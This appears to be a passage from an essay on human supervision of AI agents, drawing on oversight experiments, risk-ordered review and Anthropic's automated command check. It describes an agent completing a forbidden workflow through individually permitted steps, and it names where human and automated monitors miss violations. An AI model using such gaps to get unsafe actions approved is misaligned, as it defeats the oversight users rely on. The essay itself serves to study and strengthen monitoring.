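A test that uses seeded errors can easily be too short. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a supervisor who catches 70% of errors on average has a 24% chance of passing on the first try and a 56% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A supervisor who catches 80% on average has a 37% chance of failing on the first try. Seeding more errors would make the result fairer, as would combining each person's results from several months instead of counting only the best attempt.

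Increasing the number of agents in stages can stop a company from adding them faster than a person learns to check their work, but it cannot make anyone better at spotting errors. It also reduces output if cautious limits hold back people who could safely supervise more agents.

### More informative requests

Changing what supervisors see may be easier than changing the supervisors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

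Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each person used one of four displays. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but put the instructions at the top and showed the combined effect of the agent's steps, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

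| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (s) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 1.6 |
| Instructions and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 1.8 |

The sensitivity figures, calculated from the approval rates, suggest that people with more information became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They also became more willing to object, which explains why they rejected more of the safe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

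People still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays when the violation depended on several linked steps. The statement of combined effects also relies on software that traces where each file came from, and this software missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. When it missed one, the display would wrongly suggest to the supervisor that the request was safe. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so people would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in ordinary work, where they are less common.

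People took about twice as long with the fullest display as with the simplest. Answering 60 short requests an hour takes a supervisor about 16 minutes. With the fullest display, at 33 seconds each, they could answer only 29 in the same time. If requests are improved this way, each agent has to send fewer of them, unless the supervisor takes on fewer agents. Reducing the number is not enough by itself, since people in Yan's experiment received fewer requests and blocked a smaller share of the harmful actions.

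The kind of information supervisors see can also affect how many errors they find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people tried three kinds of summary of an agent's work. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A supervisor may therefore catch more errors with a list of what the user asked for and what the agent assumed than with a detailed account of the agent's steps.

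Forcing supervisors to write a comment before each approval would probably help less. Bainbridge notes that plants made operators keep logs to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Review ordered by risk

Supervisors who can't check everything should start with the work where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. Suppose agents finish 20 risky pieces of work a day, with a 10% error rate, and 80 routine pieces, with a 2% error rate, and the supervisor has time to check 30. Choosing at random would expose the supervisor to 30% of the errors on average, while checking all the risky pieces and ten routine ones would expose them to 61%.

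This order would also double the share of checked pieces that contain an error, from 3.6% to 7.3%. Since people object more readily when errors are more common, they might catch a larger share of the errors they see.

Whoever ranks the work can be wrong. If an agent rates its own work and mistakes a risky change for a routine one, the change goes into the pile that the supervisor barely reads. The ranking should depend on facts the agent can't easily get wrong, such as whether a change touches payments or can't be undone. The ten routine pieces should be chosen at random, so the supervisor has a chance of catching errors in the ranking.

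### What an automated check leaves for people

An automated check can take over most routine approvals, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It may also leave people with a harder job. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

Errors are rarer among the actions that pass the check. If one in 100 actions is dangerous and the check blocks 89% of those, only about one in 900 of the actions that get through is dangerous. A supervisor looking for dangerous actions will then see almost nothing but safe work.

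The commands that the check lets through also seem harder to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The check probably makes people worse at detecting the errors that remain, but it is still worth having because it let through only about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. A company is mistaken if it treats human review of everything the check allows as a strong second safeguard.

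People still have to decide on some of the actions the check blocks. These requests should contain real problems more often than ordinary requests do, which may make people more willing to object. But Claude Code also returns to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to take over a session that is already going badly, perhaps after weeks without reviewing a command. Bainbridge described a very similar situation in industrial plants.

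Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers will get less everyday practice as the check spreads. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Companies that depend on such reviewers should have them practice on errors the check has missed, because ordinary work will no longer provide enough practice.
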